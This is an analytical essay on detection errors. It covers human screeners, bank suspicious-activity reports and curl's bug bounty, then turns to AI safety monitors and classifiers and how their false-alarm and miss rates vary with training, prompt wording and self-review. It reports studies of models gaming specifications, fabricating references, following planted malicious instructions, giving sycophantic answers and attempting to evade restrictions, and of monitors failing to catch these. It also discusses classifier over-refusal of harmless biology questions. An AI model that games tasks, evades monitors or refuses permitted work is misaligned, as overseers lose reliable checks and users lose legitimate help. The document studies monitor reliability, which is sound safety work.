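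Feedback may explain why rare targets make people too reluctant to report targets in these experiments and too ready to see threats in Levari's. People who are repeatedly told that "nothing there" was right learn that targets are rare. Without feedback, people who keep answering "nothing there" may start to wonder whether they are missing something. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was considerably larger when people got feedback after every image. They conclude that laboratory studies may overstate the effect in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right.

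*When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals miss fake IDs, points out that screeners can't get full feedback at work, because nobody would need them if the right answer were already known. The feedback they do get may be one-sided. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which researchers exaggerated how many cancers people had missed. Participants became too willing to report cancer, which reversed the usual effect. A workplace that investigates every known miss but never counts false alarms might have the same effect on its staff.

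Rewards can also reduce misses. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, though rarity still affected performance more than reward did. Better detection may come with more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven changes to the task, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only change that helped people find more rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but this also raised the number of false alarms.

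### Banks that cry wolf

Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and government agencies use the reports to decide what to investigate. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2006) modelled what happens when the fine for failing to report is too high.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each report costs a bank $50 in staff time, and the bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that proves to be laundering. It saves money by reporting whenever the chance of laundering times the fine is more than $50. With a fine of $1,000, it will report any transaction with more than a 5% chance of being laundering, and if the fine rises to $50,000, that threshold falls to 0.1%.

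Suppose the bank has 100 transactions that each have a 20% chance of being money laundering, 1,000 with a 2% chance and 10,000 with a 0.2% chance. Each group contains about 20 real cases.

| Fine for a missed case | Reports filed | Real cases reported | Precision | Real cases found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| $50,000 | 11,100 | 60 | 0.5% | about 0.5 |

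The higher fine triples the number of real cases reported, but an agency that can investigate only 100 reports and cannot rank them finds almost none of those cases. A bank that reports every transaction helps the agency choose what to investigate no more than a bank that reports nothing.

The agency would lose nothing if the bank attached an honest probability to each report. But the bank has little reason to do the extra work, because any report protects it from the fine. Lowering the fine would solve the problem in this example, as would charging the bank $2,450 per report, which would raise the threshold back to 5% even with the $50,000 fine.

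Takáts reports that the empirical evidence is consistent with the model. This support is limited because the number of reports could also rise if laundering became more common or banks got better at spotting it.

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used detailed Italian data to test the effect of pressure more directly. They compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities took further action afterwards. The increase included higher-quality reports, contrary to the fears raised by the crying-wolf argument.

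This result is evidence that pressure does not always make reports less useful, but it is compatible with Takáts's argument about excessive fines. Some pressure can help when a bank reports too little, because it still has strong cases to report. The Italian banks may have been in that position. Regulators could tell when the pressure had become excessive only if they knew how suspicious the additional reports were.

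### The curl bug bounty

Until the end of January 2026, the curl project paid people who reported security flaws in curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. It stopped because, it said, the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Shortly before the announcement, the project received seven reports in 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*.

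AI makes it profitable to send reports that are almost certainly wrong. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000. If each possible flaw takes a week to investigate, people will pursue only the promising ones. But someone who can have a chatbot write a report in a minute would earn $60 an hour on average even if only one report in 1,000 were valid, and the project's maintainers would have to check all 1,000.

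Reporters also exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Every report was labelled critical, according to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, quoted in LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. To discourage bad reports, Stenberg added a form that asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people didn't work well because they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped somewhat, but not enough.

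AI also helped find real flaws. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The project's problem was therefore that it paid for good reports while senders lost almost nothing by submitting bad ones. Still, curl is one project, and nobody ran a comparison with and without payment. AI tools were also improving quickly, so a change in report quality after the bounty ended would not by itself show what effect the payments had.

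### Which incentives inflate reports, and which cause misses?

The bank and the bug reporter face versions of the same decision. If p is the probability that a case is a real threat, reporting it pays when

p × (reward for a hit + penalty for a miss) > (1 − p) × penalty for a false alarm + cost of reporting

The bank reports weak cases because the penalty for a miss is high. Curl's reporters sent in weak cases because a hit was valuable and a false alarm had little downside for them, and AI made this worse by making reports easier to write. Rewarding hits and fining misses both lower the threshold for reporting, so an organization can't avoid the problem by replacing bonuses with punishments.

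People will miss more threats if the incentives are reversed. A high penalty for false alarms raises the threshold for reporting a threat, and so does having to spend hours writing each report. A penalty for misses has little effect if nobody discovers them. An airport screener who lets a gun through may never hear about it, but will immediately see the delay caused by searching a harmless bag. The screener might therefore have more reason to wave bags through, even if the official penalty for missing a gun is severe.

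### Changed beliefs or changed reports?

The bank in the example knows that most of its reports are about harmless transactions. It is being cautious to protect itself, and it inflates the threat only if it describes a 0.2% chance as strong suspicion.

The experiment with forensic experts is better evidence that beliefs changed. After it ended, the researchers sent the participants their results. They generally thought other people were the ones at risk of bias. Those in the public sector suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Experts who had deliberately adjusted their scores would have known they were biased, though they might not have admitted it.

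Experts can also present the same score differently, which checking the scores alone would not reveal. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 experts who assess sex offenders. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting a score that made the risk look as low as possible.

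In the dog study, the researchers changed the handlers' beliefs by lying to them, and the locations of the reported alerts changed to match. But they recorded only what the handlers reported. A handler might have unconsciously signalled to the dog, misread its behaviour, or called an alert that never happened. Lit recommended repeating the study with video to look for hidden cues.

Levari's participants had no reason to exaggerate, and some had a reason to stay consistent, so they probably weren't changing their answers on purpose. They may have seen the faces differently, or they may only have started using the word "threat" more broadly. Researchers could tell these apart by asking for the probability of a specific event, such as an attack, and comparing the answers with what happened. None of these studies randomly assigned some people to be paid for each threat they found and then asked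 how likely they thought each threat was, so the evidence that payment makes people believe threats are more likely is indirect.

The curl reports show that a person can pass on an inflated threat without having formed a belief about whether it is real. Someone who submits a chatbot's report without checking it may not know whether the flaw exists. In that case the sender isn't lying, but the maintainers still have to investigate the report.

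## Do AI monitors see threats in harmless behaviour?

In tests, AI monitors often flag harmless behaviour, sometimes in more than half of harmless cases, and many of them also miss real misbehaviour. Developers can make a monitor report too many threats through the examples they train it on, the errors they penalize and the instructions they write. The models in the tests below date from 2024 to early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

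### What a 90% score means when threats are rare

A detector trained on equal numbers of threats and harmless cases overstates the chance of a threat when threats make up less than half of the cases it is used on, as the study of ovarian tumours showed.

Odds make the error easy to correct. In balanced data, the odds of a threat are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at the case, so the odds implied by a score s, which are s ÷ (1 − s), come entirely from the evidence. A score of 90% means that the evidence multiplies the odds by 9. In use, the starting odds depend on the base rate b, so

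corrected odds = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [b ÷ (1 − b)]

If one case in 10,000 is a threat, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by 9 gives 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. If threats made up a share of the training data other than half, the resulting odds also have to be divided by the odds of a threat in that data.

| Score learned on balanced data | Probability if 1 case in 100 is a threat | Probability if 1 case in 10,000 is a threat |
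|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 8% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

The formula also explains why rebalancing overstated the odds of malignancy roughly fourfold in the tumour study. The true starting odds were 1 to 4, because 20% of the tumours were malignant, but rebalancing set them to 1 to 1.

The correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so a reviewer who starts with the highest scores will still read the same cases first. It works only if threats and harmless cases each look the same in use as they did in training. It also needs very precise scores. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a score of 99.9% becomes a 9% chance of a threat, while 99.99% becomes a 50% chance, and a test on a few hundred harmless cases is too small to distinguish those scores.

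The formula also doesn't help when a language model is asked how likely a threat is and answers "90%", because nobody knows the base rate behind that answer. The operator has to compare the model's answers with what reviewers later find.

### Penalties for misses and rewards for faults

During training, a model adjusts its scores to reduce a penalty called the loss. The usual loss for a yes-or-no question is smallest, on average, when the score equals the true probability. Developers who worry about misses sometimes multiply the penalty on real threats by a weight, w. If a case has a true probability q of being a threat and the model gives it a score p, the expected loss is

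−w × q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p ÷ (1 − p) = w × q ÷ (1 − q). The weight therefore multiplies the odds by w, just as copying every threat w times would. With a weight of 10, a case with a 5% chance of being a threat gets a score of about 34%. Dividing the odds by 10 recovers the 5%, provided that somebody recorded the weight.

Rewards can have a similar effect on a model that writes reports. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. Suppose a code reviewer gets one point for each real bug it reports and loses c points for each bug it invents. Reporting a possible bug raises its expected score if the probability that the bug is real is above c ÷ (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, that threshold is 50%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the model maximises its expected score by reporting every bug it can think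 of, much as a bank facing heavy fines reports every transaction.

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, an early fault-finding model, to criticize code, partly on bugs that people had inserted deliberately. It found many real bugs but also reported some that didn't exist. Language models also invent bugs without this training, so the result doesn't prove that the training caused the false reports.

### When unfamiliar looks hostile

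An anomaly detector trained only on normal activity can measure how rare something is, but not whether it is more common in attacks. Suppose a company's engineers start using a new programming language, which appears in one in 1,000 harmless sessions. If it also appears in one in 1,000 attacks, seeing it doesn't change the odds that a session is an attack. If it appears in one in ten attacks, seeing it multiplies those odds by 100. The detector would give the session the same high score in both cases.

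Detectors trained on both harmful and harmless cases can also fail on unfamiliar ones. For example, the malware detector that Canale tested labelled many harmless programs built with unfamiliar tools as malicious, with almost complete confidence. Correcting for the base rate wouldn't fix this, because the harmless programs in use no longer resemble those in the training data.

Safety classifiers make a related mistake, known as over-refusal, when they block a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a classifier might block a question about how to kill a frozen computer program because the word "kill" also appears in questions about murder.

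### Suspicious and neutral instructions

An operator can also bias a monitor by asking a loaded question, such as "How did the agent hide its tracks?" *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, tests whether models reason from false assumptions built into questions.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how wording affects a search for security flaws. They gave eight language models the same 870 pieces of C and C++ code under different instructions. Half the pieces had a known flaw, and the rest were their harmless counterparts. A neutral instruction was to say whether the code was safe or vulnerable. A more suspiciously worded one was to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines".

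The suspicious wording raised the average hit rate by 16 percentage points over the neutral wording, but it also raised the false alarm rate by about 20 points. DeepSeek V3.1 caught 65% of the flaws, up from 33%, and flagged 64% of the harmless code, up from 28%. Llama 4 flagged 99% of the harmless code, up from 91%.

Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob, because across all their experiments each one-point change in the hit rate came with about the same change in the false alarm rate. Precision stayed near 50%, the same as random flagging when half the code is vulnerable. Under the suspicious wording, a flag from DeepSeek multiplied the odds of a flaw by only 1.01, so it was almost worthless as evidence.

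The test was hard, because a flawed function and its repaired version can differ by only a few lines. The models also saw little context and had at most ten words to explain each verdict. The false alarm rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary code, but the evidence for an effect of wording is stronger, because the code stayed the same when the wording changed. Part of that effect may be justified, since a model asked about violations has reason to flag code that breaks a guideline even if it isn't open to attack.

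Other instructions described the consequences of a mistake. Warning the models that a missed flaw could lead to a serious breach changed the average hit rate by less than one point. Telling them that recognizing safe code prevents delays from false alarms lowered it by 25 points. The researchers suggest that models already assume a miss is serious when they look for flaws. If so, operators may gain nothing by adding a warning about breaches, and may cause many more misses by mentioning delays.

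Descriptions of the programmer affected some models too. Llama 3.3 flagged 35% of the harmless code when told that a long-standing contributor had written it, and 80% when told that the programmer was a newcomer whose earlier work had been rejected as inefficient. The descriptions had much less effect on the commercial models.

A model that changes its yes-or-no verdicts may only have lowered its threshold, which would be caution rather than inflation, but the models' explanations suggest inflation. When told that a senior security engineer had written the code, GPT-5.2 correctly flagged nine vulnerable pieces that it had passed under the neutral wording. A test that scores only verdicts would count all nine as correct, but GPT-5.2 named the real flaw in only two of them, was partly right about two more, and named the wrong flaw in the other five.

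*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which correct verdicts about vulnerable code often came with fabricated or unverifiable reasoning. It also describes a possible remedy, which is to make models reason from the evidence first. In a study of poorly designed code, models accepted false premises in their instructions unless they had to do this.

### Asking a reviewer to explain the fault

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that asking a model to explain its verdict, which people often do in the hope of more careful thinking, can make false alarms more common. Jin and Chen gave five models a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks and asked whether each solution met the requirements.

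On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no. It rejected 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to explain any fault and fix it. GPT-4o was told to give its verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't simply have led it to find a fault. Rejections may have risen because instructions about what to do after a "no" make "no" seem like the expected answer.

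Other models changed less, and not always in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36% of the correct solutions when it had to explain and fix faults, up from 26%. Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer when it only had to explain its answer, but more when it also had to supply a fix.

On a larger set of tasks, the stricter instructions, which asked GPT-4o to explain and fix faults, reduced the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. That is at least 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. Half of the programs in the test were buggy. If only one in ten had been, there would have been at least 126 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught.

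Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 wrongful rejections by the reason the model gave. Nearly half cited an error in the program's logic, often without an example that would make it fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of these false alarms were false claims about what the code did.

### AutoMonitor-Bench

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of several kinds of misbehaviour. Its 3,010 cases came in pairs, so that each request had one response with misbehaviour and one without.

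The largest group, with 1,172 cases, covers safety and permission violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request. Another 962 cases concern sycophancy and bias, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt suggests a wrong one. The other 876 concern specification gaming, in which a model appears to complete a task while defeating its purpose. In one example, a user asks for academic references and mentions that nobody will check whether they are real, and the model makes some up.

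Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation was moderate (−0.54) and accounted for under a third of the variation between models. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had comparatively low rates of both, so switching to a better model can sometimes reduce both kinds of error.

The researchers also compared a prompt that asked only for a verdict with one that asked the monitor to quote evidence of any misbehaviour. They published detailed results for four models, which were as follows for safety and permission violations:

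| Model | Miss rate, verdict only | Miss rate, with quotes | False alarm rate, verdict only | False alarm rate, with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 46% | 29% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 0% | 47% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 1% | 40% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 4% | 52% | 47% |

Three of the four monitors raised more false alarms when they had to quote evidence. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the requirement leads monitors to read too much into passages that are easy to quote. But the prompt that asked for quotes also differed in telling the monitor to look for features that "could degrade safety or reliability", which is a broader category than misbehaviour. False alarms increased even though this prompt also told the monitor to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient.

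Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's overall miss rate from 36% to 18% but raised its false alarm rate from 32% to 48%. The same change cut Qwen3-14B's false alarm rate from 39% to 29% and left its miss rate unchanged.

Some apparent false alarms may be correct. For harmful questions, the researchers took pairs of responses from an older dataset in which people had chosen the better of two. The better response may still be harmful, and if it is labelled "benign", a monitor that flags it is counted as raising a false alarm.

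As in any balanced test, precision also looks much higher than it would be in use. With the verdict-only prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an overall hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 36%, so about 70% of its flags were correct. If one case in 10,000 were misbehaviour, only about one flag in 4,200 would be correct at the same rates. This calculation is only illustrative, because ordinary work might trigger fewer false alarms than the test, where many of the harmless responses were to prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour.

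### Training a monitor on the wrong examples

Yang, Hu and colleagues then tried to improve a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples). They collected 153,581 examples and trained separate versions of the model on different categories of example.

The version trained on question-answering examples of sycophancy and bias missed little misbehaviour in almost every category, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless cases. The same training had a milder effect on the larger Qwen3-8B, whose false alarm rates ranged from 18%, in the category it had trained on, to 79%. Outside that category, the larger model seems to have learned to flag more cases without learning to tell misbehaviour from harmless behaviour.

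Training on other examples made the monitor lenient. After training on insecure code, Qwen3-4B's miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with a 3% false alarm rate. But the model then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on all the categories lowered false alarms overall, but raised the miss rate for specification gaming in code from 49% to 70%. Either version would look nearly perfect if tested only on insecure code.

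These results show that fine-tuning can push a monitor in either direction, but they don't show which feature of the examples was responsible. The categories differ in what the monitor is supposed to notice, but also in subject, length and how openly the misbehaviour appears.

### When resisting a hint looks like cheating

Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested such monitors by planting misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The researchers counted a model as misbehaving if it switched to the hinted answer, but not if it kept its original one.

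Some monitors flagged models for resisting the hint. In one case, data attached to the question listed C as the answer. The model wrote that the data might be wrong and kept its own answer, B. The monitor reported that the model had relied on the data and taken a "bias-driven shortcut". Another monitor reported several problems, including that the model's answer conflicted with the planted answer key. The instructions for the main monitor listed many kinds of misbehaviour and invited it to name others, though they also told it not to speculate.

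The study reports an average "over-sensitivity" of 31% to 59%, depending on which model the monitor was reading, and says that only 1% to 4% of cases were misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Both figures can be above zero even when a monitor makes no mistakes, so they are not ordinary error rates. The researchers calculated over-sensitivity by multiplying the share of all answers flagged by the share of answers that stayed the same. If 20 answers out of 100 follow the hint, the other 80 stay the same, and a monitor flags exactly those 20, the formula gives an over-sensitivity of 20% × 80%, or 16%. The formula for missed misbehaviour also gives 16%, although the monitor missed nothing.

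Even so, the monitor clearly flagged too much. Its over-sensitivity figure for Qwen3-14B, one of the larger models, was 55%, so it must have flagged at least 55% of that model's answers. The models in the study switched to the hinted answer only about 20% to 27% of the time. At least a quarter of Qwen3-14B's answers were therefore flagged even though the model had not switched.

Results depended heavily on the monitor. On the same task, GPT-4o-mini raised the most false alarms, while GPT-5-nano raised few but missed more misbehaviour. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained a smaller monitor on cases where these two disagreed, pairing a correct report on each case with a mistaken one. The trained monitor did best on most kinds of hint, but it was tested on the same kinds it was trained on. The training also made it worse at judging hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access.

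### When monitors are too lenient

A monitor can miss many cases of one kind of misbehaviour and raise many false alarms about another. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, monitors tended to miss sycophancy. With the verdict-only prompt, Qwen3-14B missed 49% of sycophancy cases and flagged 14% of the harmless ones. For safety violations, it missed 14% and flagged 52% of the harmless cases. Asking for quotes helped less with sycophancy than with safety violations, perhaps because a hint can influence a whole chain of reasoning without showing up in any one sentence.

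A monitor that raises many false alarms can still miss many real problems. On one of Jin and Chen's sets of tasks, Mistral Small 3.1 rejected 40% of the correct programs and accepted 40% of the buggy ones, so a rejection raised the odds that a program was buggy by a factor of only 1.5.

Models are especially lenient when they review their own work, as coding agents often do. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions when they appeared in a user's message or in the model's own earlier reply. The models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own reply.

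The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. It also affected bad work more than good, which made the two harder to tell apart. The AUC for separating correct code from incorrect was 0.99 when models judged code in a fresh conversation, but 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in the same reply. In another test, where the code followed malicious instructions planted in a file, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve it.

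Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect, and more reasoning didn't consistently help. The practical remedy is to show the action to the monitor in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker or absent when other models or people had produced the examples. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of such examples, so they could easily overlook the problem.

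A monitor can also miss misbehaviour because the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal it. Researchers have hoped that a model that needs to write out its reasoning to do a task would have to reveal what influenced it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring can fail even then. The cause is unknown, and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters. The paper also notes a weakness in its measure. A model could get a perfect score by claiming that every detail of a question had influenced it, and a monitor would then have no way to tell which details really had.

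### Do these tests measure intent?

None of these studies measures how often monitors misjudge a model's motive, as distinct from how often they raise a flag. *AutoMonitor-Bench* comes close in its cases of specification gaming, where two reviewers had to agree that the model had pursued apparent success while violating the purpose of the task. When asked for quotes, monitors also described the misbehaviour and rated its severity. But the miss and false alarm rates depend only on whether the monitor raised a flag. A monitor that flagged an invented reference as a careless error would get the same credit as one that flagged it as deliberate fraud.

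Shahriar and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 had named the real flaw in the code, which doesn't show whether it can judge motives correctly. The monitor that accused a model of taking a shortcut, even though the model had rejected the hint, did get the model's reasons wrong, but one example can't show how often this happens. Wu and Shi counted explanations that mentioned malice, but they asked about a human employee rather than an AI model.

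To measure the error in monitors, researchers would need transcripts in which the same harmful action has different known causes, such as an ambiguous request in one and planted instructions in another. They could then score the monitor's stated cause separately from its decision to flag.

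## How often do monitors in use at AI companies flag harmless activity?

AI companies sometimes publish how often their monitors flag something, but rarely what share of those flags were correct. The published rates vary widely. One Anthropic classifier blocked almost every question about biology, while OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents raised a serious alert on fewer than one task in 10,000. In the few cases where outsiders can estimate the share of correct flags, nearly everything flagged was harmless, mainly because there were few or no real threats to find.

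### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers that pass certain requests to an older, less capable model, a switch the company calls a fallback. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The company believed Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that such a person could disguise a request as ordinary research. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

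Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In an anonymous outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions (36%) from a standard exam collection. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
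| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The two figures are compatible. Half of the test questions were about biology, chemistry or medicine, which probably come up in only a small share of ordinary sessions, so the 36% depends mostly on the tester's choice of subjects. The samples were also small. None of the 45 questions about mathematics, philosophy and econometrics was blocked, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 6%, and the gap between school biology and virology could be chance. The test still supports Anthropic's own description of the launch classifier as blocking harmless questions because of their subject.

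A low threshold like this need not inflate the threat. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that it considers very likely harmless but blocks anyway. But the tester used Anthropic's coding tool, where users saw an error message that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy", although Anthropic knew that most requests of this kind were innocent. One of the blocked requests was an exam question about natural selection in giraffes. The false alarm also did more harm there than in a chat, because the tool stopped with an error instead of switching to another model.

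User complaints are a poor guide to how often monitors flagged harmless requests. *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) mentions sessions that stopped mid-task and a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made", but nobody counted the harmless requests that went through. Users also can't report false alarms they never see. At launch, Anthropic planned not to tell users when it weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about developing AI models. It reversed this decision within 48 hours after strong criticism, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

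### What an 85% cut means

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework became much less likely to trigger fallbacks, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them.

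Suppose the original classifier blocked 100 biology requests and the new one blocks 15 of them. If the other 85 were all harmless, at most 15% of the original blocks were correct. If the new classifier also catches every harmful request the old one caught, its precision (the share of its blocks that are correct) is nearly seven times as high. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous material, but it didn't publish the classifier's precision or the share of harmful requests it catches, so outsiders can't tell whether the update let through any harmful requests.

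The 85% drop may also be limited to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is how Anthropic describes it in *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version. Anthropic's August post applies the figure to all biology fallbacks. If a classifier blocked 85% fewer of these harmless requests but just as many from professional biologists, total fallbacks would fall by less than 85%.

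The announcement is similarly ambiguous about cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and also that they intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding tool. These are different quantities. If 80 of every 100 interventions had been false positives and the update removed 60 of those, interventions would fall by 60% but false positives by 75%.

Part of the reduction came from a policy change. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them. Blocking such a search was correct under the old policy but would now be a false alarm, so the number of blocks can fall even if the classifier gets no better at telling defenders from attackers.

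Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, according to the system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. In the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the later Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine cybersecurity work. The company considers its false positive rates lowest for blocks related to biology, copying the model's abilities and developing AI models. It charges for requests blocked in these categories before the model answers, but not for requests blocked at that stage in other categories. Charging only where it trusts its classifiers most is sensible, but customers would need the actual rates to judge whether the charge is fair.

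The precision of the biology classifier also depends on what counts as a threat. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to hand over to another model when a toxicologist asks about a poison, so that block is correct by Anthropic's rule. If only people planning harm count as threats, almost every such block is probably a false alarm. Security analysts similarly distinguish false alarms from alarms that correctly detect an activity with a legitimate purpose.

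### A nuclear classifier with no false positives

Anthropic has also reported on a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. On artificial test data, it caught 94.8% of the dangerous questions and flagged no harmless ones. The company took this as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The test does not support a conclusion that strong. The classifier labelled 96.2% of all the test questions correctly, and its only errors were missing 5.2% of the dangerous ones. Those misses were 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of the questions (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been dangerous. Only about a quarter were harmless and could have caused a false alarm, whereas in real use almost all questions are harmless.

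A company can tolerate more false alarms from a classifier that only passes cases to a better one. Anthropic describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and a more accurate one checks only what the first flags. Users don't notice a false alarm at the first stage unless the second stage repeats it. A flag rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage produced it.

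### Sixty-two flags and no clear misuse

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology were accidentally off on the platforms where contractors rate the answers of Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges during that period, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The setting that turned off the blocking also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged.

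Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts it had kept. The model flagged 62, not counting deliberate safety tests. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmful and harmless uses, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

If only clear misuse counts, the precision of this search was zero. That doesn't mean the model flagged transcripts too readily, because it flagged only about one for every two million exchanges, and every flag was bound to be false if no contractor was trying to build a weapon. The result also doesn't rule out misuse, since staff checked only the flagged transcripts and some deliberate tests.

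### Anthropic's monitors of its own agents

Anthropic's staff use Claude agents to write code and run experiments, and other copies of Claude check records of that work afterwards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes two monitors. One reads only what an agent writes, including its reasoning, and flags 1.2% of the traffic it monitors. The other also reads what the agent was responding to, and flags 1%. Further filtering discards 95% of the second monitor's flags. Researchers then read about 50 records a week from the whole system, each covering an agent's work on a task.

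If nearly all of the traffic is harmless, the second monitor's false alarm rate is close to 1%. In the earlier example with that rate, one transcript in 10,000 was bad and less than 1% of flags were correct. If the 95% of flags that the filtering discarded were all false alarms, at most 5% of the original flags were correct.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get round restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If the monitors flagged 1% of those outputs, fewer than one flag in 100 was for such an attempt. The comparison is rough because the 1% figure comes from an earlier model and other kinds of misbehaviour could also justify a flag.

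An early version of the second monitor, which gave its verdict without reasoning first, flagged 0.3% of traffic. A later version that reasoned first flagged 1%, though the traffic may also have changed between the two measurements. The later version caught 100% of artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, up from 92%. But it caught five of seven real transcripts that Anthropic had selected for reckless behaviour or security risks, one fewer than the early version. Seven cases are too few to show that the monitor got worse at catching real problems, but they don't suggest that the extra flags helped.

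Anthropic tested the later filtering less thoroughly. It added five transcripts from an internal exercise to one day's traffic, and the filters passed four of them on to researchers. With only five cases, the true share of such transcripts that would reach researchers could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The company also updates the filters regularly without measuring how this affects the number of threats they discard.

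By August, Anthropic had moved the second monitor to a newer Claude model. The security blogger's summary includes no new flag rate, but researchers were still reading about 50 trajectories a week. That number probably depends more on how many they have time to read than on how often agents misbehave. A system designed to pass on the 50 most worrying trajectories would still pass on 50 if misbehaviour doubled.

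### OpenAI's thousand alerts

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' trajectories over five months and published the results in March 2026. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and no real conversation triggered one at the highest level, according to IT Brief UK. Many of the 1,000 came from employees testing the system.

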